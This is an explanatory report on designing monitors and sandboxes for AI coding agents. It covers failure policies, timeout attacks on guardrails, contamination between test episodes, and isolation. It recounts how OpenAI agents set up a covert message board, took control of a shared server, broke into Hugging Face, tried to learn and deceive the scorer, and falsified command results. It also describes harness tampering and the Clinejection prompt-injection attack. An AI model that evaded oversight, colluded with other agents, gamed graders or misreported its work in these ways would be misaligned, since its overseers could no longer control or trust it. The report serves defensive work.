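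Warnings don't solve this if nobody knows what to do with them. In *clamscan results*, a thread on openSUSE's forum, a user had received a warning that ClamAV was scanning only the first 27 MB of a decompressed file. He asked whether he needed to scan it again with a higher limit. An automated harness would need a rule for this, and if it only counts infected files, the warning has no effect. (A later section describes an alert that failed to stop an evaluation.)

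Large AI services also fail open in some circumstances. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter on its Azure OpenAI service is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering and returns the usual success code. The only sign is an error entry in the detailed results, which Microsoft advises developers to check for.

Similarly, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform continues without screening if Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* notes that a response without a block doesn't prove that any screening took place, and recommends counting skipped and failed checks separately from clean ones.

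These companies made this choice because a chat service that stops whenever its filter has a problem will annoy many harmless users. The company's monitor is different because it checks code changes, which can usually wait.

In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, an operator can register an *admission webhook*, a separate program that Kubernetes consults before accepting a change. If that program times out or returns an error, the `failurePolicy` setting determines whether Kubernetes rejects the change ("Fail", the default) or lets it through ("Ignore"). Add-ons may ship with the weaker "Ignore" setting. KEDA, a tool that adjusts how many copies of a program run, did so in version 2.13, according to its *Admission Webhooks*.

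Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends "Ignore" for webhooks that alter requests, because an outage would otherwise block compliant changes. It also recommends checking the final state separately. The company could likewise let a tool that reformats code fail open and make the last check before a merge fail closed.

Exceeding a limit can also switch off a protection that works on small inputs. IT Brief New Zealand's *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows* (2026) reports that Claude Code stopped directly enforcing users' deny rules in very long chains of commands and asked for approval instead. Adversa AI's *Claude Code security bypass* attributes the flaw to a change made for speed.

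### Ten thousand checks a day

Suppose the company's monitor performs 10,000 checks a day, and 0.5% of them time out for innocent reasons, such as a slow server. If the monitor fails open, those 50 items go through unchecked. If it fails closed and sends them to people who take 10 minutes to review each one, it creates a little over eight hours of work a day. A manager could reasonably decide that this is too much work for 0.5% of the items, most of which are harmless.

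That decision assumes that harmful items time out no more often than others. Let N be the number of checks, h the share of items that are harmful, and q the chance that a harmful item times out. A fail-open monitor lets through

N × h × q

harmful items a day because of timeouts. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, there are 10 a day. With q at the average of 0.5%, one of them gets through this way every 20 days.

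Now suppose whoever wrote those 10 items can make the monitor time out at will. Then q is 1, and all 10 get through every day. The number of timeouts rises only from 50 to about 60, and the average rate from 0.5% to 0.6%. Someone watching that rate could easily mistake the change for an ordinary bad day, even though timeouts now let through 200 times as many harmful items.

The better the monitor, the more harm attackers can do by forcing it to time out and fail open. If it would have missed half of the harmful items anyway, forcing timeouts only doubles the number that get through, from about five a day to about ten. If it catches 99% of the harmful items it finishes checking, forcing timeouts raises the number from about one a week to about ten a day.

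If the monitor fails closed, the same attack sends about 60 items to people, who take 10 hours to review them. Somebody at least looks at the harmful items, but may still not recognize them as harmful.

### Evidence that text can slow a monitor down

An author can delay a test run by writing a slow program. Delaying the language model is harder, but Kumar, Roh and Naseh (2025) did it in *OverThink* by putting unrelated puzzles into material that reasoning models consulted. These models write intermediate text, called reasoning tokens, before they answer. On three sets of questions, the puzzles increased the number of reasoning tokens by factors of 13, 46 and 12, while the answers still fitted the questions. An operator who looked only at the answers would have missed the attack, and users often can't see the reasoning.

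Unrelated puzzles do little to lengthen the analysis written by guardrails, which are monitors that approve or block an agent's actions as it works. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried six earlier methods on a guardrail built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and none lengthened its analysis by more than 20%. But when they used text related to the safety check itself, eight models wrote 13 to 63 times as much analysis as usual. Several of these models were small or old by late 2026, so the figures may not describe current monitors.

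The researchers also had an agent do 10 tasks in a web shop while a guardrail checked each action. In tests with both the hostile text and a time limit, the limit was 30 seconds.

| Hostile text | Rule after a timeout | Tasks completed | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No time limit | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Yes | Allow | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Yes | Block | 3 of 10 | 34 |

Ten tasks are too few to read much into the differences in completion, and the timeouts matter more. Under the "allow" rule, the agent filled in payment details and placed an order in 11 steps, and 10 checks timed out during those steps. Under the "block" rule, the guardrail stopped 34 of 55 actions.

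Hostile text in a README made a coding agent's security reasoning 26 times as long on average. Zhou and colleagues estimate that this would raise the time spent on security checks during one task from about two minutes to nearly an hour. They appear to have multiplied the usual time by the increase in tokens. The text also made the agent label ordinary actions as high-risk, and it would remain in the repository for the next agent to read.

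The damage can spread if several agents share a guardrail. In another experiment, a single check took more than 12 minutes, 148 times as long as normal. Agents that had nothing to do with the hostile text waited about two minutes for their turn, and the whole system completed 23% less work.

A limit on the guardrail's output stops it from running forever but doesn't produce a verdict. In the shared system, the guardrail exhausted its limit and passed malicious material it would normally have blocked. Zhou and colleagues also found that a common detector of prompt injection missed their texts. They argue that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow the misleading structure more faithfully, but their results on this are mixed. One text slowed GPT-4o-mini by a factor of 28 but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by only 7.

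Another defence is to watch the reasoning as it appears and stop it when it starts repeating itself. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) tested such a monitor on two attacks. For one small model, the worse attack raised token use to 34 times normal, and the monitor reduced it to 0.11 times normal. That saves money, but an answer that short has probably ended early. The operator still has to decide what to do when a check ends without a verdict.

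### Whether failing closed lets an attacker stop all work

The drawback of failing closed is that anyone who can make a check fail can stop the company's work. Kubernetes operators have caused such stoppages by accident. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, a training exercise, retells an outage in which a webhook set to "Fail" stopped responding. Kubernetes then rejected every change the webhook was supposed to approve, including the changes needed to restart the webhook. Cisco warns that one failed webhook request can keep essential components from starting and eventually bring down the whole cluster.

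Both cases show that the monitor shouldn't have to approve its own repair. Kubernetes advises that a webhook not check the part of the system it runs in. The company could let two people jointly approve an emergency fix without the monitor, as long as no coding agent can use the same route.

The objection to failing closed is stronger for a guardrail that checks live actions. If an agent is halfway through moving customers' data, stopping it may leave the data inconsistent. A code change waiting to merge can usually wait until morning, although delaying a security fix leaves customers exposed. But if the check fails open, an attacker who can force timeouts gets unchecked access instead of the ability to cause delays.

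The company can also stop one source from delaying everyone else by limiting how many human reviews each agent can trigger. Suppose 100 coding agents produce the 10,000 changes, and one of them starts causing 1,000 timeouts a day. If every unfinished check goes to a person, reviewers get 167 extra hours of work a day. With a quota of three human reviews per agent per day, they get half an hour, and the agent's other 997 changes wait. Honest agents would average one innocent timeout every two days. If those timeouts were independent, some honest agent would exceed the quota only about once every six days.

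Quotas depend on identifying the source correctly. Google Cloud gives each project its own Model Armor limit of 1,200 requests a minute, but all applications in a project share that limit, so one can use it all up. An agent that can start new agents might obtain a new quota for each, so the company should count their requests against the agent or person that started them. A quota per agent would also fail to stop a poisoned library used by every project, because all the agents would appear to cause the timeouts. Grouping unfinished checks by the files and libraries they share would help identify the library.

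Reserved capacity prevents a similar problem with machines. If ten machines run the inspections, ten slow changes from one agent can occupy all of them until the time limit expires. Limiting each agent to two machines at once leaves eight for the others. Each agent also needs its own spending limit, because if all inspections draw on one daily budget, an expensive artifact in the morning can use up the afternoon's money.

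### Holding an item for review

A monitor that can report only "pass" or "fail" has to misreport any check it doesn't finish. It needs a third result, "not checked", which stops the change from merging without implying that anyone did something wrong. Google Cloud's Model Armor now makes this distinction. When a filter finds nothing, it returns "no match found" if the text is within its limit and "execution skipped" if the text is longer. The limit for prompt injection detection has also risen to 10,000 tokens.

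The third outcome is useful only if the next program handles it properly. A program that blocks a text only after a match will let a skipped text through. LiteLLM's *Model Armor* describes a safer default in LiteLLM, software that passes requests to language models. If an attached document is too large or LiteLLM can't decode it, LiteLLM blocks the request and gives the reason. An operator can change one setting to let such documents through unscanned.

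Most held changes needn't go to a person immediately. The monitor can retry once, on a separate machine with a longer time limit, which should clear many timeouts caused by a busy server. If the second attempt also fails, the monitor can return the change to the coding agent and ask for a smaller one, or for a program that prints less, since a reviewer's time is more valuable than an agent's. A person then sees only the changes that still can't complete a check, along with the reason and the number of unfinished checks from the same source.

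Held changes must not be approved automatically just because they have waited too long. If the company merges anything that has waited for a week, to keep the queue short, an attacker can get a change merged by filling the queue and waiting.

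## Contamination carried from one test to the next

A monitor tests one change after another, and something from an earlier test may remain when the next one starts. An *episode* is one complete test run, from setting up the environment to recording the verdict. *Cross-episode contamination* means that something left by one episode changes a later episode or its verdict. Signal claimed that a scanned phone could alter Cellebrite's reports on other phones, which would be contamination of this kind.

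Contamination can affect a later test even when the code in that test isn't malicious. Suppose code in one repository replaces the test runner on the monitor's machine with a copy that always reports a pass. The monitor will then pass broken code in later tests, and nobody will find the cause by examining that code. Contamination can also be accidental. If a test leaves a server running in the background, the next program may fail because it needs the same network port.

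### Where leftovers survive

| Carrier | What an earlier episode can leave | Possible effect on a later one |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | A changed program | The test runner reports false results |
| Build cache | A compiled library that doesn't match its source | Another project builds with the altered library |
| Package server | A package, a file or a message | A test installs the package, or an agent reads the message |
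| Repository history | A finished solution | An agent copies it |
| Saved settings | A new permission or a disabled check | The monitor skips the check |
| Monitor's memory | A false note about a project | The monitor ignores a real fault |
| Reused credentials | A copy of a key | Other code acts with the key's privileges |

Operators usually think of the disk as a carrier of contamination between tests. Several other carriers are easy to miss because they are outside the machine that the operator resets.

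Some monitors keep notes between inspections. They may record, for example, that a certain warning in a certain project is usually a false alarm. If a comment in one repository gets a monitor to save such a note, the monitor may ignore a real fault months later, after the comment has been removed.

### How a small risk adds up

Let p be the probability that an episode leaves a lasting change, and suppose nobody resets anything. Episode k starts clean only if all k − 1 episodes before it left nothing, so it starts contaminated with probability

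1 − (1 − p)^(k − 1).

If p is 0.1%, episode 1,000 has a 63% chance of starting contaminated. The company's monitor makes 10,000 checks a day, so if it spreads them over ten machines, each machine reaches its 1,000th episode within a day.

Regular resets make a large difference:

| Reset | Chance that the last episode before a reset starts contaminated | Expected number contaminated, out of 1,000 |
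|---|---|---|
| Never | 63% | 368 |
| Every 100 episodes | 9.4% | 48 |
| Every 10 episodes | 0.9% | 4.5 |
| Every episode | 0% | 0 |

These figures assume that episodes are independent, that p stays the same and that a reset removes everything. They also include leftovers that change no verdict. If a repository's author is trying to leave something behind, p may be close to 1, and even with a reset every ten episodes, one hostile repository could affect up to nine others.

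The assumption about resets fails most easily when machines share a service. Suppose the company resets every machine after every episode, but all ten use one package server that nobody resets. Let the chance that an episode leaves a lasting change on that server be s = 0.01%, a tenth of p. The ten machines together run 10,000 episodes a day, so the last episode of the day starts contaminated with probability 1 − (1 − s)^9,999, which is also 63%. By then the contamination can reach every machine.

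### The shared package server at OpenAI

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on a benchmark called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit security flaws. Each agent worked in its own container with no direct internet connection. The agents had to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal server running Artifactory, JFrog's package-storage product. Many of the agents used the same credential.

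OpenAI also invited three researchers to investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their joint account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers 26 June to 13 July. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's timeline.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
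| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the server, the earliest case OpenAI has found |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the server |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but the evaluation continues |
| 4–6 July | The server fails under the agents' traffic, and OpenAI rebuilds it |
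| 7 July | Evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates another alert, links its agents to the attack and stops the evaluation |

The agents ran in separate containers but shared an Artifactory server. According to Wijk and colleagues, Artifactory doesn't isolate its users' activity, so an agent could see which packages others were fetching even before any of them tried to communicate. Agents could also leave messages using only the permissions they needed to install packages.

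### The June alert and the return of the board

On 27 June, responders received an alert about an agent scanning the internal network. They traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that an internal team had seen the message board, and agents using the internet without permission, a month earlier.

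The detector worked, but people decided to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the board's significance in early July, when the server broke down and responders discovered the takeover.

The rebuild erased the old messages. OpenAI also removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, and restricted the requests they could make. The board was back a day after evaluations resumed. Agents could still create folders on the server and read the names of each other's folders, so they put messages in those names instead of in files.

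The models may also have carried over something they learned in training. OpenAI reports that the internal research model behind most of the activity had trained during the period when agents had the earlier board and internet access. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their environment, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply over one training run. Erasing the server could not remove what the model had learned. However, an agent looking for help might have thought of starting a new board even without the earlier experience.

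### What the agents wanted to know

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then assigned work to hundreds of others.

Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's developers think 30–40% of the tasks may be impossible. The two figures measure different things, because a task can be possible even if no model has solved it, and a model can get a right answer without using the intended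 flaw.

Within hours, the agents on the board had found a general way to produce the expected answers. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also examine how they got each answer, so instead of simply submitting the answers, they spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer didn't examine how the agents got their answers, so the answers alone would have earned full marks.

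This made both passes and failures hard to interpret. An agent could pass with help from others. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, so an agent might have failed only because it ran those experiments.

### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer and less to get answer keys. Their explanation fits the later stages better, because the agents on the board could already produce the answers. OpenAI's explanation fits some of the earlier activity, when agents were asking each other for published evaluation material.

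The accounts also differ on whether agents altered the records of their own work. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. Wijk and colleagues found false command results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts it gave the investigators. Wijk and colleagues published before seeing OpenAI's report, so they couldn't address the difference.

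Neither account is fully independent. OpenAI was investigating itself, and it could remove non-public information from the other report. The outside team had six days on site and far too much text to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse most of it. The team says the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They also worried that reading the transcripts might encourage the model to collude with those agents.

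### Leftovers from the attack, and the repairs

On 9 July an agent got the server to store altered content under the name of a trusted container image. Any test that later requested that image could have run the agent's version. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no sign that another test had used the altered image.

Ten days later, in a separate evaluation, a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the server's cache, including the key the server used to sign credentials. Agents in this evaluation used the key to make themselves administrators again. Deleting the accounts the earlier agents had created would not have prevented this, because anyone with the key could make new ones. The operator has to replace such a key as well as remove the copies.

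On 20 July OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It blocked ExploitGym from running and then removed the package server from that research environment. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines, with separate network controls around each sandbox and the wider cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach.

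OpenAI also now expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In June, the evaluation continued unless somebody decided to stop it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but it made that assessment after the breach, when it knew what to look for.

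### Answers left in repository history

A Git repository stores a project's history, and a copy can include versions made after the one a test uses. If the container image for a task like those in SWE-bench still has those later versions, the agent can look up the developers' fix.

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (May 2026) describes how agents could cheat to some degree on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and three versions of SWE-bench, the four benchmarks the company had used to test its coding models. Agents could find solutions in leaked history in the images or by searching the web. This is a borderline case of contamination because the answers came from the projects' developers, not from an earlier test. But the tests reused the same images, so a mistake in preparing one could affect every run that started from it.

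Poolside removed the leaked history, offered its fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers and used the repaired images for all the scores it published. It then had an AI judge check every run for these kinds of cheating and, after a manual review, found no significant cheating. The judge looked for specific known strategies, so this result is only weak evidence that the runs were free of others.

The company in the running example could create the same problem by reusing a working folder. If one coding agent's attempt stays on an old branch, the next agent can copy it, including its mistakes. A monitor that compares the two attempts may then treat their agreement as evidence that both are right.

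### Tampering that later versions inherit

Some AI agents improve themselves by rewriting their own harness, the software that runs the model, measures its results and selects which version to keep. Each new version starts from an earlier one, so a bad change can persist without any leftover file or message.

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) studied how often this happens. They use "harness tampering" more broadly than this report has so far, to include permission breaches and incomplete or wrongly attributed records. Their definition doesn't depend on intent, so a programming mistake can count.

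The test required changes whose correct labels were known, so GPT-5.6 Sol inserted pairs of edits into real harness changes. Each pair had one edit that tampered and one harmless edit in the same place with the same apparent purpose. Various models then had to tell the two apart. Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate, at 90.4%, but GPT-5.6-Luna reached 89.6% for about 3% of the cost. When Luna had to find the tampering in a whole change by itself, it located 74.9% of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

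The researchers used Luna to audit published runs from five systems. In the table, an iteration is one round of changes. ScientistOne, a research system, doesn't rewrite its own harness, but its agents can change the files and settings they work with.

| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Average findings in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Not traceable |
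| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

In HyperAgents and DGM, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present after 80 to 100 iterations. Selection could explain part of this, because a change that raises an agent's recorded score makes that version of the agent more likely to become the parent of the next one, even if the change doesn't improve the agent.

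The percentages of affected iterations are less certain than they look, because a change can contain many edits and Luna, the auditor, could wrongly flag any of them. If it wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless edits, each independently, it would flag at least one edit in 48% of clean changes with ten edits. The true false-alarm rate is probably lower, because the harmless edits in the test resembled tampering, and Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's findings by hand. The persistence of early changes is more relevant to the company. If the company lets its monitor revise its own prompts or tests after each inspection, a bad revision could affect every later verdict.

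### The Cline build cache

A build cache stores downloaded libraries and finished parts of a build so that later jobs can reuse them. This saves time, but it also lets one job supply code to another.

In December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, a popular open-source coding agent, added an AI agent to sort incoming GitHub issues. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could take over this agent through a prompt injection. The attacker could then use the issue-sorting job to poison the cache used by the nightly release jobs, and steal the credentials for publishing Cline when a release job ran. The nightly credentials had the same access as those for the main releases.

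Khan published the flaw on 9 February 2026. Eight days later, an attacker used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attacker followed the route Khan had described. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the release installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on the machines of developers who updated during an eight-hour window. GitLab's advisory says the rest of the package was identical to the legitimate version.

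Khan dates the end of the vulnerability to 9 February, so the attacker had probably taken the credential by then. Closing the route into a cache doesn't undo an earlier theft, and the credential still worked on the 17th. Cline's maintainers later revoked it and switched to a publishing method in which GitHub vouches for the release job.

The company can avoid this problem by never letting a trusted job read a cache that an untrusted job can write to. Release builds and the program that records verdicts should start without any files from the tests.

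### Finding contamination

A *known-clean image* is a saved copy of a machine's starting state, made before any test has run. The company can record a checksum of the image, start each episode from the image, and compare the machine with it afterwards. The differences show what a test would have left behind without the reset, and counting them over many episodes gives an estimate of p. But a checksum can't reveal a problem that was already in the image when it was made, so the benchmark images that Poolside repaired would still have matched their checksums.

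An operator can plant markers to test whether information can pass between episodes. During one episode, the operator writes a different random string to every location that a test can reach. In the next episode, a program searches for those strings, and any string it finds shows which location carried it over. The search has to include names, listings and error messages as well as file contents, given how the second board at OpenAI worked. The operator should also plant markers in episodes that run at the same time, since a reset between episodes doesn't separate those. OpenAI is adding tripwires and automatic probes to its own research environment.

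Checking a few episodes can't rule out rare leftovers. If p is 0.1%, a check of 100 episodes will find nothing about 90% of the time. The company would need to check about 3,000 episodes and find no leftovers to be 95% confident that p is below 0.1%.

An operator can detect contamination from carriers that nobody thought to check by repeating old tests in both a used environment and a fresh one and comparing the verdicts. Some verdicts will differ by chance, so the operator also needs to know how often two fresh runs disagree. Poolside ran each benchmark four times because single scores varied widely. Running the same tests in a different order can also reveal contamination, because a verdict shouldn't depend on earlier tests.

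### Which verdicts to withdraw

When the company finds contamination, it should question every verdict since the last provably clean state, because an investigation may find leftovers earlier than the first one it knows about. At OpenAI, responders to the failure on 4 July found a takeover that had begun on 26 June, and the later investigation found a file from 20 April.

Frequent resets reduce the number of verdicts the company has to consider. If it resets a machine completely every ten episodes, a leftover on that machine can affect at most nine later verdicts. For a shared server that nobody has reset for two months, the company would have to consider 600,000 verdicts.

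To narrow the list further, the company should store, for each verdict, the image, cached files, packages and credentials that the test used. It can then withdraw only the verdicts that depended on the contaminated item. The company has to keep these records where tests can't change them. Poolside keeps a similar record for its models, which lets it trace any evaluation result back to the training run that produced the model.

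A withdrawn verdict should be marked "not checked" until the monitor has repeated the test in a fresh environment. The monitor should start with passes for code already in use, since a wrong pass may be harming customers now. It should also retest rejected code, because contamination can make good code fail.

Repeating a test is not enough if somebody has used its verdict to train a model. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it, and moved copies of that model family to restricted storage.

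### Whether resetting everything is too slow

If a full reset takes 30 seconds and the company runs 10,000 checks a day, resetting after every check would occupy each of its ten machines for more than eight hours. Resetting after every tenth check would reduce this to 50 minutes, which gives an operator a reason to do so.

Large AI developers already avoid the choice for individual tests. During training, Poolside creates a container for each attempt and removes it after scoring. Several thousand run at any moment. All the containers can share one unchanging base, so the system only has to create and discard the part that a test can write to. The next section covers disposable machines in more detail.

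Shared services are harder to keep clean, because rebuilding something like a package server after every test would be too slow. But many don't need rebuilding if tests can't change them.

| Shared service | Can tests have read-only access? | Where changes go |
|---|---|---|
| Base images | Yes | A separate process publishes new ones |
| Package mirror | Yes | A separate process adds packages |
| Original repository | Yes | Each test works on its own copy |
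| Build cache | Yes, if only trusted jobs fill it | Each test has a private layer, deleted afterwards |
| Monitor's saved notes | Tests need no access | A person approves new notes |
| Test database | No | Each test gets a new copy |
| Log storage | No | Tests can add entries but not read or change them |

A service that looks read-only may still change when somebody reads from it. Many package mirrors fetch a missing package on request and keep it for the next user, so one test's request affects what another test sees. The company should fill its mirror in advance, turn off fetching on demand, and hide the record of what other tests have requested. A test that needs a missing package then can't finish, and the change being tested has to wait until somebody adds the package.

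## Designs that keep a compromised test from compromising the monitor

Fresh machines and read-only services stop one test from affecting the next, but hostile code can still do anything inside its own test. The company can plan for this by assuming that the code will take over the whole test environment and limiting what it could then change. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of giving an agent access into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. A company that assumes a takeover treats the failure as certain and works on limiting the damage.

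Someone who controls the test machine can read everything on it, contact everything it can reach, rewrite every record it keeps and choose the result of every calculation it makes. The design therefore has four requirements:

- The machine holds no secrets.
- It has no route out except a channel for its results.
- Something outside the machine records the evidence that matters.
- A program elsewhere makes the verdict.

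Let R be the set of reports the test machine can send, o the measurements that the host makes from outside, and D the deciding program. Whatever the hostile code does, it can only cause an action in the set

{D(r, o) : r ∈ R}.

If D can only pass, fail or hold the change under inspection, an author whose code completely takes over the test can only choose among those three outcomes for his own change. This limit holds only if the report is the only way out of the test environment and no report can trigger a bug in D, so the report should be short and simple.

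NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists similar controls for coding agents. It requires limits on network access but only recommends keeping secrets away from the agent. For a monitor, both can be required, because its tests can usually run with throwaway passwords.

A malware scanner that broke the first two requirements leaked credentials in 2026. During a test of its hacking abilities, Anthropic's model Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. According to Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI security, a security company that routinely installs packages to scan them for malware ran this one, and the code sent credentials back to Claude. The scanner had given hostile code access to both credentials and an outbound connection.

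Claude's test environment also had internet access when it shouldn't have. Anthropic had told the model in its prompt that it had no access, but Anthropic and its evaluation partner had misunderstood each other. An operator should therefore check whether an environment is isolated by trying to reach outside systems from inside it.

### Rebuilding the company's inspection

A small controlling program on a separate machine starts the inspection. It fetches the repository, creates a new virtual machine from a known-clean image and copies the repository in as ordinary files, so the token for the repository server never enters the test machine. The monitor's language model also runs outside the test machine and sends commands into it, which Willison calls an external sandbox. A hostile build script therefore has no keys to steal, and if it replaces the test runner, the replacement lasts for only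 one test. During that test, the script can still falsify any record inside the machine.

The tests need libraries from the company's read-only mirror, but a mirror is usually a server, which hostile code can attack. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, reports that OpenAI's agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in their shared package server. The company can avoid this by copying the approved packages onto a disk and attaching it to the test machine as read-only. The machine then needs no network connection, so a script can't send anything out or download more malware, although a poisoned package already on the disk will still run.

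Removing a sandbox's network connection is much stronger protection than telling programs not to use it. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* describes a proposed scale for sandbox protections, from 0 for no enforcement to 4 for a structural limit. A setting that directs programs to send traffic through a proxy scores only 1, because hostile code can ignore it.

The controlling program sends each test's input into the machine and reads back a reply. Suppose the project has 200 tests and each reply may contain at most 1,000 bytes. The whole report fits in 200,000 bytes, and the controlling program rejects anything longer or in another format. The machine sends its log separately as plain text, up to a fixed limit, and the host measures running time and memory use itself. No other files leave the machine. These restrictions contain floods of output and most attacks on parsers, but the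 replies can still be false.

The ban on other files matters because a file can do harm after the test has ended. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) summarises research by Pillar Security in which an agent never left its sandbox but wrote a file there that a trusted program outside later ran. Showing results to a person is also risky. Willison describes a flaw in ChatGPT that let content in a sandboxed preview take control of the page around it and read a signed-in user's private data. OpenAI fixed the flaw. A company can avoid this kind of problem by showing reviewers the log as plain text.

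The program that decides whether to accept the change runs on another machine and compares the replies with the correct answers, which never enter the test machine. It holds the change if a reply is missing or malformed. A forged report of success therefore has no effect, but code that answers correctly during the test and misbehaves later will still pass.

Finally, the controlling program deletes the test machine and its writable disk, whatever the test's result. If somebody may need to investigate, it copies the log to separate storage first. Deletion removes anything the code left inside the machine, but not code that has escaped to the host, so the company should also rebuild its hosts regularly.

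The deciding program should run on different hardware from the tests. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked agents in separate virtual machines to try to exchange data, and they could do so through the hardware they shared. Most of the channels were slow and hard to exploit, and channels of this kind need a cooperating program at each end.

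### Tests that need an outside service

Some programs can't run without a service such as a payment system or an online map. The company's best option is usually to run an imitation of the service inside the test machine. If the test needs the real service, the company has to open a connection out of the machine and control what uses it.

Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes a sandbox from Amazon Web Services that does this for AI agents. An agent's commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic all pass through checkpoints that block anything the operator's rules don't allow. The checkpoints share a history, so a rule can block web requests after the agent has read customer data. This resembles the fences in Dongol's proofs.

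The agent also never holds the real access keys for services the operator has configured. It gets a placeholder for each key, and the gateway substitutes the real one as a request leaves. Hostile code can copy the placeholder, but the copy is useless elsewhere. While the test runs, the code can still send requests through the gateway, which will add the real key. The operator therefore needs a separate limit on what each key can do. In one of AWS's examples, a rule caps an agent's spending through a payment service at $100 a day.

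Data can also leave through a permitted address. Willison notes that Anthropic overlooked one such route through its own file service. In Strands Box, any files that the operator gives directly to the agent bypass the rules and the history. Marc Brooker, who wrote AWS's description of the design, concedes that it relies on more trusted code than some alternatives, and that a bug in that code could let an agent get past the rules. A test machine with no connection avoids all these problems, so the company should use this kind of gateway only for tests that need a connection.

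### What a sandbox shares with its host

Programs open files, send data and start other programs through requests, known as system calls, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program that exploits a flaw in the kernel can take over the whole machine, so it matters which kernel the sandboxed code can reach.

A container gives programs a restricted view of the host's files and processes, but the programs still use the host's kernel. gVisor, originally from Google, puts a substitute kernel between the programs and the host. This kernel handles the programs' requests itself and makes a smaller range of requests to the host. A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel on hardware imitated by software on the host. That software can have flaws too, so a *microVM* such as Amazon's Firecracker imitates only a few devices.

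Large AI companies use all three approaches. According to Willison, Anthropic runs code in gVisor for its Claude website and in a full virtual machine for Cowork, its desktop assistant. When Claude Code runs on a developer's computer, it relies on restrictions built into the operating system.

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) measured five products, each at its default settings, on one Linux machine. The table shows how many kinds of system call each product made to the host during a data-analysis job, and how many of 14 kernel features known from past attacks the code could reach.

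| Product | Type | Kernel that the code uses | Kinds of system call to the host | Risky features within reach (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | Container | The host's | 62 | 11 |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | gVisor's | 41 | 5 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | Its own | 25 | 11 |
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | Its own | 13 | 7 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM | Its own | 8 | 12 |

As expected, the container made the widest range of system calls and the microVMs the narrowest. The risky features in the last column don't follow that order. Arrakis exposed one more than the container did, partly because it let code inside use the host's virtualisation interface. A company therefore can't judge a product by its type alone. However, code that can reach a feature can't necessarily exploit it, and the outcome also depends on the kernel inside the sandbox.

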